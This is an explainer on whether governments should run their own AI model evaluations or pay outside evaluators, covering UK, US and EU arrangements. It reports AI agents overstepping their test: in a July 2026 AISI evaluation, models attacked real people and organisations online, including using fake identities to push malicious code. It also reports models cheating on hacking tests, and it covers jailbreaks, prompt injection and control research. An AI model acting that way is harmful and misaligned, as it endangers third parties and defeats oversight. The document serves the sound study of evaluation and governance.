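# Should governments test AI models themselves or pay outside evaluators to do it?

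## What is the choice, and who tests AI models now?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, run many of these tests themselves. Since 2023, several governments have wanted their own results, which they can get in two broad ways. A government can hire scientists as public employees to run the tests, as the UK and the US have done. Or it can use public money or authority to support outside evaluators, which are nonprofits, companies and university groups that belong to neither the government nor the developer.

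*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK government's testing team, the AI Security Institute, describes four kinds of test. In the cheapest, software asks the model a set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric from domain experts. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a goal, often to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand, for instance to see how far it will help with a particular crime. Uplift studies, the slowest kind, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

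In *Independent evaluations*, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) accepted that developers' internal tests were more mature than independent ones at the time. It still thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would and often keeps the results private. Governments, unlike developers, also need test results to prepare hospitals, banks or the police for what is coming. But the AI Security Institute considers the science still too young for an independent evaluation to establish that a system is safe.

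### The institutes and the outside evaluators

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration set it up, also in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* treats as a shift of mission towards competitiveness and foreign threats. In September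 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", in an order quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* shows. Most of its published work carries the older initials, CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

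The outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against the people who built it. Irregular, a company called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests models' hacking ability. Its tests include simulated network attacks and finding software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

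### What goes wrong when the developer hires the tester

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) presents outside assessment as a way to reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal review. How far it does so depends on who hires the evaluator. A developer that commissions its own assessment may choose and pay the evaluator, decide what it sees and approve what it publishes. Even if the developer never asks for a favourable result, an evaluator that wants another contract, or early access to the next model, has a reason to soften a finding or avoid an awkward question, and readers of the report cannot tell whether it did. Many evaluators are also small, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that this means they can become financially dependent on the companies they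 assess.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Its sample contract clauses require assessors to get written approval before publishing research, and they class the assessor's own work product as confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Paying regardless of the result removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but assessors who hope to be invited back still have a reason to please the company. The approval clause also gives OpenAI the final say over what they publish about its models.

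METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). This reduces METR's dependence on developers but doesn't end it, since a developer can withdraw access as easily as money. The pressure on an evaluator also depends on what other support it has. In the discussion beneath *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, said that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten the organisation's existence.

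Better contract terms can partly protect an outside evaluator's independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine the company's internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the visiting team and picks the employees they may talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes publication terms from Apollo that are stronger than the 2025 clauses. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers can then at least judge roughly how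 much to discount the report, though OpenAI still chose the evaluator.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that its members also bring in outsiders for specialist knowledge or extra staff during busy periods. A conflict of interest hardly matters when the developer is buying help for itself rather than being checked, but it does matter when the public relies on the same work as evidence that a model is safe.

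### Testing is six tasks

Choosing between in-house and outside testing involves several decisions, because different people can decide what to test, build the test, run it, pay for it, interpret the result and publish it.

Deciding what to test starts with a risk model, which traces how an ability, such as finding flaws in software, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute notes that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. For weapons and hacking, that makes a strong case for a government with intelligence services to decide what to test. The case looks weaker for scheming, because developers hold most of the useful evidence.

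Building the test means writing the questions or practice networks, drafting the marking rubrics and finding out how humans score on the same material. AISI does this before a model arrives, and even drafts the results report, because there is little time before a release. A finished test or tool is easy to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. The outside assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5 likewise included a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit.

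Testing a model requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tooling and tuning to bring out its full ability. Without it, a low score may only mean that the evaluator didn't try very hard. AISI has piloted three tiers of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, a week or two of manual work follows. Full expert red teaming, sometimes with an uplift study, takes several weeks.

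There are also tests that most outsiders can't run. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. The experiment required infrastructure that few organisations outside the major labs have, so OpenAI ran it itself. It asked outside assessors to review the method and results, and changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations.

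Interpreting the results looks like the hardest task to outsource completely, because someone still has to judge what a score means for risk. AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a minister can infer little about the other areas from a poor result in one. A successful result can also be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking will count it as a success, even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. A government that buys tests from others therefore has to know enough to specify the work and judge the results.

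Paying for a test and publishing its results can also be handled separately from the other parts of testing. Donors can fund a test that neither the government nor the developer designed. The Future of Life Institute recorded one arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently after the company reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while the company also issued its own summary of their key findings. The public can therefore receive two accounts of the same test, which may emphasize different things.

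A government could, then, have its own analysts choose which route to a biological weapon to test for, pay a nonprofit to write the questions, have its own staff run them on an unreleased model, and publish only a summary. Each of these is a separate decision. The European think tank interface has argued for both approaches in the EU, with public money for a market of outside assessors and more evaluation capacity inside government.

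### Five arrangements

In practice the tasks tend to come in bundles.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | Government employees | Government employees | Government |
| Contracted testing | Government specifies it | Outside evaluator | Government |
| Grant funding | Largely the recipient, who owes no specified test result | The recipient | Government |
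| Licensed evaluator | Evaluator, under rules that government sets or approves | Private evaluator with government approval | Usually the developer |
| Commissioned by the developer | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Outside evaluator | Developer, if the evaluator accepts money |

CAISI tests models in-house. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The European Commission's AI Office has sought contractors, putting technical support for evaluating general-purpose models out to tender in 2025. AISI also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants. It describes that money as support for research into solutions, so the grants are unlikely to produce prompt evaluations of specific new models.

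Licensing exists more in bills and proposals than in practice. Some laws call the licensed body an "independent verification organization". Cavanaugh and Camilleri outline a similar system for Britain, in which AISI would help set requirements for evaluators that work on critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that meet them.

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI belongs in the last row. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside the company, studying whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Several large US companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire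 external auditors by 31 December. Federal policy therefore relies partly on this kind of arrangement, which has the clearest conflict of interest.

### Access by permission

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but in both the UK and the US, access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. The American agreements began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The following month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government still hadn't released the text.

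AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This mattered in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. The administration then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption was short, at 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but longer than AISI's whole first tier of testing takes.

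A contractor would be no better placed, because its contract with the government wouldn't bind the developer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. METR's record fits this. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

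The amount of access developers allow also varies. AISI wants a version of the model that will answer any request, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to train the model further, and conversations with the developer's own testers. An evaluator who gets only a few days with the public version, with its safeguards on, will learn much less.

Voluntary access is a weakness of both state teams and contractors, so it can't settle the choice between them. Six other criteria can help. Expertise is whether the people who can do this work will take the job. Secrecy covers what testers may see, from classified threat information to a developer's trade secrets. Scale is how many models they can examine in the time available. Independence concerns pressure on testers from whoever pays them or gives them access. Political exposure is the risk that ministers or officials steer the work or suppress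 the findings. Continuity is whether the team will still exist after the next election.

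## What have the UK and US institutes built in-house?

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one AI researcher, who advised the minister on policy. Within a year its new institute, AISI, had more than 30 technical researchers (AISI, 2024). AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the team had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models (Beaumont, 2025). So a government can build a serious testing team quickly from almost nothing. The US has built one too, with a much smaller budget and less published work.

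### What each institute is for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding document, gave the institute the goal of keeping progress in AI from surprising the UK or the world, and put both safety and security within its scope. Beaumont describes the institute's remit since its 2025 name change as clearer and more focused, but it's still broad. Besides hacking and biological and chemical weapons, AISI has published research on how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, how much they flatter users and whether they would sabotage safety research. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers developers advice that could later inform formal technical standards, but says it doesn't want to mandate requirements.

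CAISI's official remit is closer to national security and trade policy. NIST tasks it with assessing foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and covert foreign influence, and with tracking how American models compare with those of rivals. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the federal government and represents US interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome. This last duty fits awkwardly with testing because it makes CAISI an advocate for some of the companies whose models it examines.

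Evaluators from other agencies may also join CAISI's tests, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who comment on AI and national security. CAISI's own headcount therefore understates how many people work on an American evaluation, though it's hard to say by how much.

### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. That estimate combines two sources. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the year, and the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, lent $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year.

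In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. It also uses the $15 million figure for CAISI, which includes the loan, so AISI would have a little under $90 million a year. That is almost nine times CAISI's funding without the loan. Leaving out the loan would explain the other ratio in circulation by November 2026, which puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's, so the two ratios don't really conflict. By November there was also a better reason to leave the loan out, because it covered only the fiscal years up to 30 September.

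The British figure is less certain, because Transformer gives only a ratio for AISI, and it's going out of date. The UK Budget of October 2026 promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, lists the money within a package of more than £415 million for AI security. Neither source gives the number of years the £120 million covers. It exceeds the annual budget that Transformer's ratio implies, so the gap between the institutes will widen a lot if most of it arrives in one year.

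American funding may rise as well. The administration requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. A House bill that a committee took up in June 2026 would authorise about $20 million. Another draft bill proposes $100 million, but according to Transformer it had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

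Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI has 100 or more technical staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people, though it's unclear whether the ratio counts everyone or only technical staff.

IFP estimated what the American institute would need to do all the work that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The second figure is close to AISI's implied budget, but it isn't independent confirmation, because IFP used AISI's staffing as one of its comparisons. IFP is also arguing for more money. Of the larger budget, $24.6 million is for building evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million is for running the evaluations and monitoring the field. IFP expects the building costs to fall after the first few years because it assumes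 a finished test can run for many years before it needs major changes, but AISI's hacking tests haven't lasted nearly that long.

### How AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

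The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice break-ins where the goal is to retrieve a hidden text. AISI sorts these by difficulty, from tasks for technical non-experts up to expert level. It ran the harder ones five times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so the limit roughly caps how long it may work. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

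AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones because a capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company chains together dozens of steps across many machines. An attack on the simulated network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt.

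Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The 30% success rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%. The test does show that the model can complete the whole attack at least sometimes, which may matter more to a defender than the exact rate.

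AISI expects that the model would have scored higher with a larger token budget, because its performance was still improving when the attempts reached the limit. But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and lacked common security software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

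Mythos Preview didn't complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI's write-up is undated, but it comes before an article of 20 April in the institute's list of publications, so AISI published the results within 13 days of Anthropic's announcement. The write-up doesn't give the date AISI received the model, so the time from access to publication is unknown.

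The findings were soon out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With samples this small, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, since no model had completed that network before. AISI had already warned in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models from each other, and it planned to build new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attack. For hacking, at least, a government has to keep paying people to build tests, so IFP's estimate of falling costs looks too hopeful.

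The Mythos test shows that civil servants can do this work at a high standard, but it's much weaker evidence that only they can. AISI has described The Last Ones in a public paper, and nothing in the write-up suggests that the exercise depended on secret intelligence. Being inside government helped most clearly afterwards, when AISI could pair its findings with defensive advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency.

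### Tools and partners

Evaluators who never see an unreleased model can also use AISI's work. Since releasing Inspect in April 2024, AISI has added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy agents under control. In June 2026, it published parts of the engineering behind its research platform.

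One of the newer tools, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing time on results that are still uncertain. Another, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did over a long task and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking matters because a model can reach the right answer in a way the test's designer didn't intend. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found such cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and CAISI has published work on the same problem.

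A small nonprofit that can download Inspect for free doesn't have to pay engineers to write an equivalent. Public money spent inside AISI has therefore made testing cheaper for everyone else, including firms that the government might later hire. This weakens the argument that governments must choose between a strong team of their own and a strong market of outside evaluators.

Outside companies also help AISI, and much of the testing described as in-house is joint work. AISI worked with Irregular on the study that found hacking tests need large token budgets, and the budget strongly affects what a test like the Mythos one can find. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* credits the institute with 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models, which turned up more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Beaumont gives the same 62,000 figure for an exercise that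 AISI ran with Grey Swan, an AI security company.

### CAISI's record

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations can't be compared directly with AISI's 30 models, because an evaluation may cover a single risk, several evaluations may concern the same model, and AISI's figure is five months older. CAISI has good access to models. NIST says that developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that their agreements allow testing in classified environments.

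Outsiders can judge only the part of this work that CAISI has published. Two of the earliest evaluations were pre-release tests conducted jointly with AISI, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Raconteur reports that Claude did far better than the comparison models in biological research, but that its safeguards were less robust and the testers found several ways round them. It also reports that the testers found unusual problems with o1's reliability and tool use.

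More recent publications concern Chinese models. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026 with its weights open to download. In July CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

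Governments have good reasons to test these models, since criminals can download them. But outside evaluators can download them too, and could do much of the same work under contract. CAISI's unusual advantage is its access to unreleased American models, though it doesn't publish most of what it learns from them. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The halt can't have covered everything, because the Kimi K3 assessment appeared on AISI's website the following month.

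Transformer also looked for the institutes' work in developers' system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. It reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The count is Transformer's own and should be treated as unconfirmed. The part about AISI is easy to believe because Beaumont describes biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic that uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request).

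Even if the count is right, it's a poor measure of CAISI's ability. A developer decides what goes into its system card, and findings from classified tests would probably never appear there. CAISI may also have looked for dangerous abilities, whereas AISI was looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. The cards can show how much the public learns from each institute, and by that measure AISI is well ahead.

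### The failure of July 2026

AISI's most serious known mistake happened during a routine hacking evaluation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the team was comparing an older simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

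Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run out of 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

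In July, AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had no need to break out of their isolated environment, and they hadn't done so. AISI had published a test of whether agents could escape in that way four months earlier. For the July work, it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were meant to show what a capable attacker could achieve with the model, and AISI describes them as common practice among evaluators.

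Other mistakes were more specific to AISI. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to wrongly conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved.

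AISI also had no system for monitoring evaluations as they happened. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic leaving its network on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and the team then stopped every run within an hour. Responding to this and similar incidents elsewhere, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

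The incident is evidence that dangerous tests aren't safe just because a state body runs them. Security depends on monitoring, network controls and checking old assumptions, and AISI fell short on all three despite its close ties to the country's cyber defence agency. A contractor using the same settings could easily have had the same result, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, so the incident doesn't prove that governments shouldn't run these tests. AISI planned to ask METR for an independent review, and public testing teams need outside scrutiny for much the same reason that developers do.

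AISI did at least turn its mistake into useful research. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, summarised in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Researchers gave the model an account of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the next step would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the account to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attack didn't fall. The model would answer that an attack was harmful and then carry it out anyway. Anthropic, which did its own analysis, responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, AISI was running Anthropic's model with weaker monitoring than Anthropic uses.

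After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it could resume most testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises.

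The work took about nine weeks. AISI kept publishing during that time, including a late-September study of how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts unauthorised attacks in simulation. But in the spring, Anthropic had taken just over a month to produce a version of Mythos that could complete a network its predecessor couldn't. A government that relies on one team for all its riskiest tests can miss an advance of that size while the team repairs its systems, unless an outside evaluator is ready to take over.

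## How do governments already pay outside evaluators?

AISI was paying outside evaluators long before its own hacking tests went wrong in July 2026. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed at least nine such contracts between January 2024 and July 2025, worth just under £12 million in total. That is small compared with AISI's implied budget of nearly $90 million a year. Some of the published descriptions are vague, but AISI mostly bought parts of tests, such as questions, marking rubrics and attack code, and did not pay anyone else to judge a model.

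### Britain's contracts

DSIT awarded two early contracts without competition. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, got £392,487 for work from January to April 2024, according to the government procurement website Contracts Finder (2024). Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, started work in February on hacking evaluations and safeguards under a £293,151 contract (Contracts Finder, 2024). DSIT gave the same reason for skipping competition in both cases, recorded on a companion site, Find a Tender: for technical reasons, no other company could supply the service. This may have been true, but naming a sole supplier also let DSIT avoid a long tender when AISI was a few months old and in a hurry.

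Later contracts attracted more bidders, at least in some fields. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records that Deloitte was one of four bidders in July 2024 for a £400,000 contract to write automated chemistry and biology tests. It was one of three for a larger contract in the same field the following February. But when AISI wanted a research partner on hacking and autonomous agents, 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. These figures suggest that by mid-2025 a government had a real choice of suppliers for hacking tests and much less choice for chemical and biological ones, though they don't show how many of the bids were any good.

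The second Deloitte contract, worth £950,000, shows how AISI divides up the work. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier writes questions or tasks, drafts the grading rubrics, and provides experts who grade answers and take the tests so that AISI has human scores for comparison. AISI gives detailed guidance on every item. Deloitte planned to subcontract about 9% of the work, for studies in a physical laboratory. DSIT advertised the job on 13 August 2024 in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) and signed the contract on 10 February 2025. Six months is tolerable for building a library of questions that AISI will use on many models, but far too slow for hiring someone to test a model that comes out next month.

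Pattern Labs had more freedom under its second contract, which DSIT (2024) valued at £459,875 for up to nine months from September 2024. In the first month, according to PublicTechnology, the company had to agree the scope with AISI's researchers and then write its own plan for finding attacks. It would then keep delivering attacks, protections against them and experiments, and meet an AISI researcher once a week. The attacks included prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's proper ones, and further training that removes a model's safeguards. The targets included the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2, all three of which were already public.

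In a smaller contract, DSIT (2024) paid Faculty, a British AI company, £298,630 to map how attackers might get at closed models and what safeguards were in place against them. AISI wanted the results for its own threat models, which means it hired outsiders even to help decide what to test.

The largest contract is the hardest to interpret. In July 2025 DSIT signed a £5 million deal with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The initial estimate was half that. Quality counted for 70% of the decision and price for 20%, which seems sensible when the buyer is paying for scarce skill. But the work is described only as supporting AISI in delivering "high quality research and evaluations", so the partner might write tests, run them, or supply people who work under AISI's direction.

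DSIT also paid companies to help it contract out evaluations. The consultancy Capgemini received a £1.875 million contract for the period from 19 December 2024 to 31 March 2025. Contracts Finder (2025) describes it as a business partner for AISI's effort to hire a series of evaluation developers. Smarter Society won £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which AISI hoped would "massively increase" the number of tests in its suite, according to DSIT (2025). Neither description separates the company's fee from any money it passed on to evaluators, so the overhead is unclear. A government that contracts out its tests still has to find suppliers, write specifications and check the work, and AISI wanted outside help with some of that too.

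AISI also commissioned an outside review of its own risk-assessment methods, for about £64,000 according to Find a Tender. That is a low price for checking an institute's reasoning, and any government with an in-house team could do the same.

The award notices for the main contracts don't state who owns the finished tests or who may publish results, though the contracts themselves presumably do. This gap in the public record matters because a supplier that can't publish is closer to extra staff than to an independent evaluator.

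### Prizes and grants

UK AISI can invite anyone to submit a test and pay for the ones it likes, rather than choosing one supplier. In November 2024, it opened a bounty on these terms for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design, which AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing and built the test, with feedback along the way. Developers would earn £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, at £100 to £200 per hour of development, which implies roughly 30 to 75 hours of work. AISI also offered to buy or license scaffolding, the tools and prompts that help a model act as an agent.

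At those rates, a hundred good tasks would cost at most about £1.7 million including the computing awards, unless AISI paid extra for exceptional tasks. That figure excludes the time AISI's staff spent reading proposals and checking submissions. A bounty also gives the buyer less control over what it receives. Bounties suit a government that already has a strong technical team and wants more ideas than that team can produce, because a government without such a team would struggle to tell good submissions from bad ones.

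The bounty paid for tests, which AISI could then run on whatever models it had. A contest can get outsiders to attack the models directly. In the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, contestants looked for ways to make AI agents misbehave. The company Gray Swan (2025) announced that the American institute had joined AISI in helping to judge the submissions. The 62,000 harmful behaviours that AISI reports having found with Gray Swan probably came from this challenge.

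Grants are different because the recipient doesn't owe AISI a result about any particular model. In October 2024 AISI offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on systemic safety, which means managing AI risks across society. Model evaluation is only one part of that work. AISI's later Challenge Fund drew more than a hundred applications in three months, according to UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reportedly reached £27 million by February 2026.

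If that figure is right, the Alignment Project alone is worth more than twice as much as all nine contracts combined, so most of Britain's spending on outside AI safety work goes to research.

### Europe's contracts and its power to appoint experts

The European Commission relies on contractors more openly than Britain does. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for six contracts, called lots, worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a model. The sixth is for software to run tests on AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety groups to bid, put the weapons and loss-of-control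 lots at €1.8 million each and the hacking lot at €2 million.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists what the five risk contractors must provide. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could do harm and what level of ability should cause alarm. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and report template. They brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. They also carry out the more complex evaluations, including red teaming and uplift studies, when the office asks.

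The new tests will be "private to the Commission". This makes sense because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them, even by accident. But it also means other governments and evaluators can't reuse or criticise the tests. AISI did make Inspect public, but Inspect is a tool for running tests and, unlike a set of questions, works just as well after developers have seen it.

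FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium that won the weapons lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), describes three years of work with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), a consultancy won the sociotechnical lot and will work with research bodies and academics from Leiden and Oxford until the end of 2028.

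The weapons lot pays six organisations a total of €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year between them. If all six lots run for three years, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year. This should be enough to design a good set of tests and do an occasional deep study, but it can't pay for thorough testing of every leading model.

The European Commission has contracted out evaluation more openly than any other government, but it still keeps a sizeable team to direct the work. Its AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to the parliamentary answer in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

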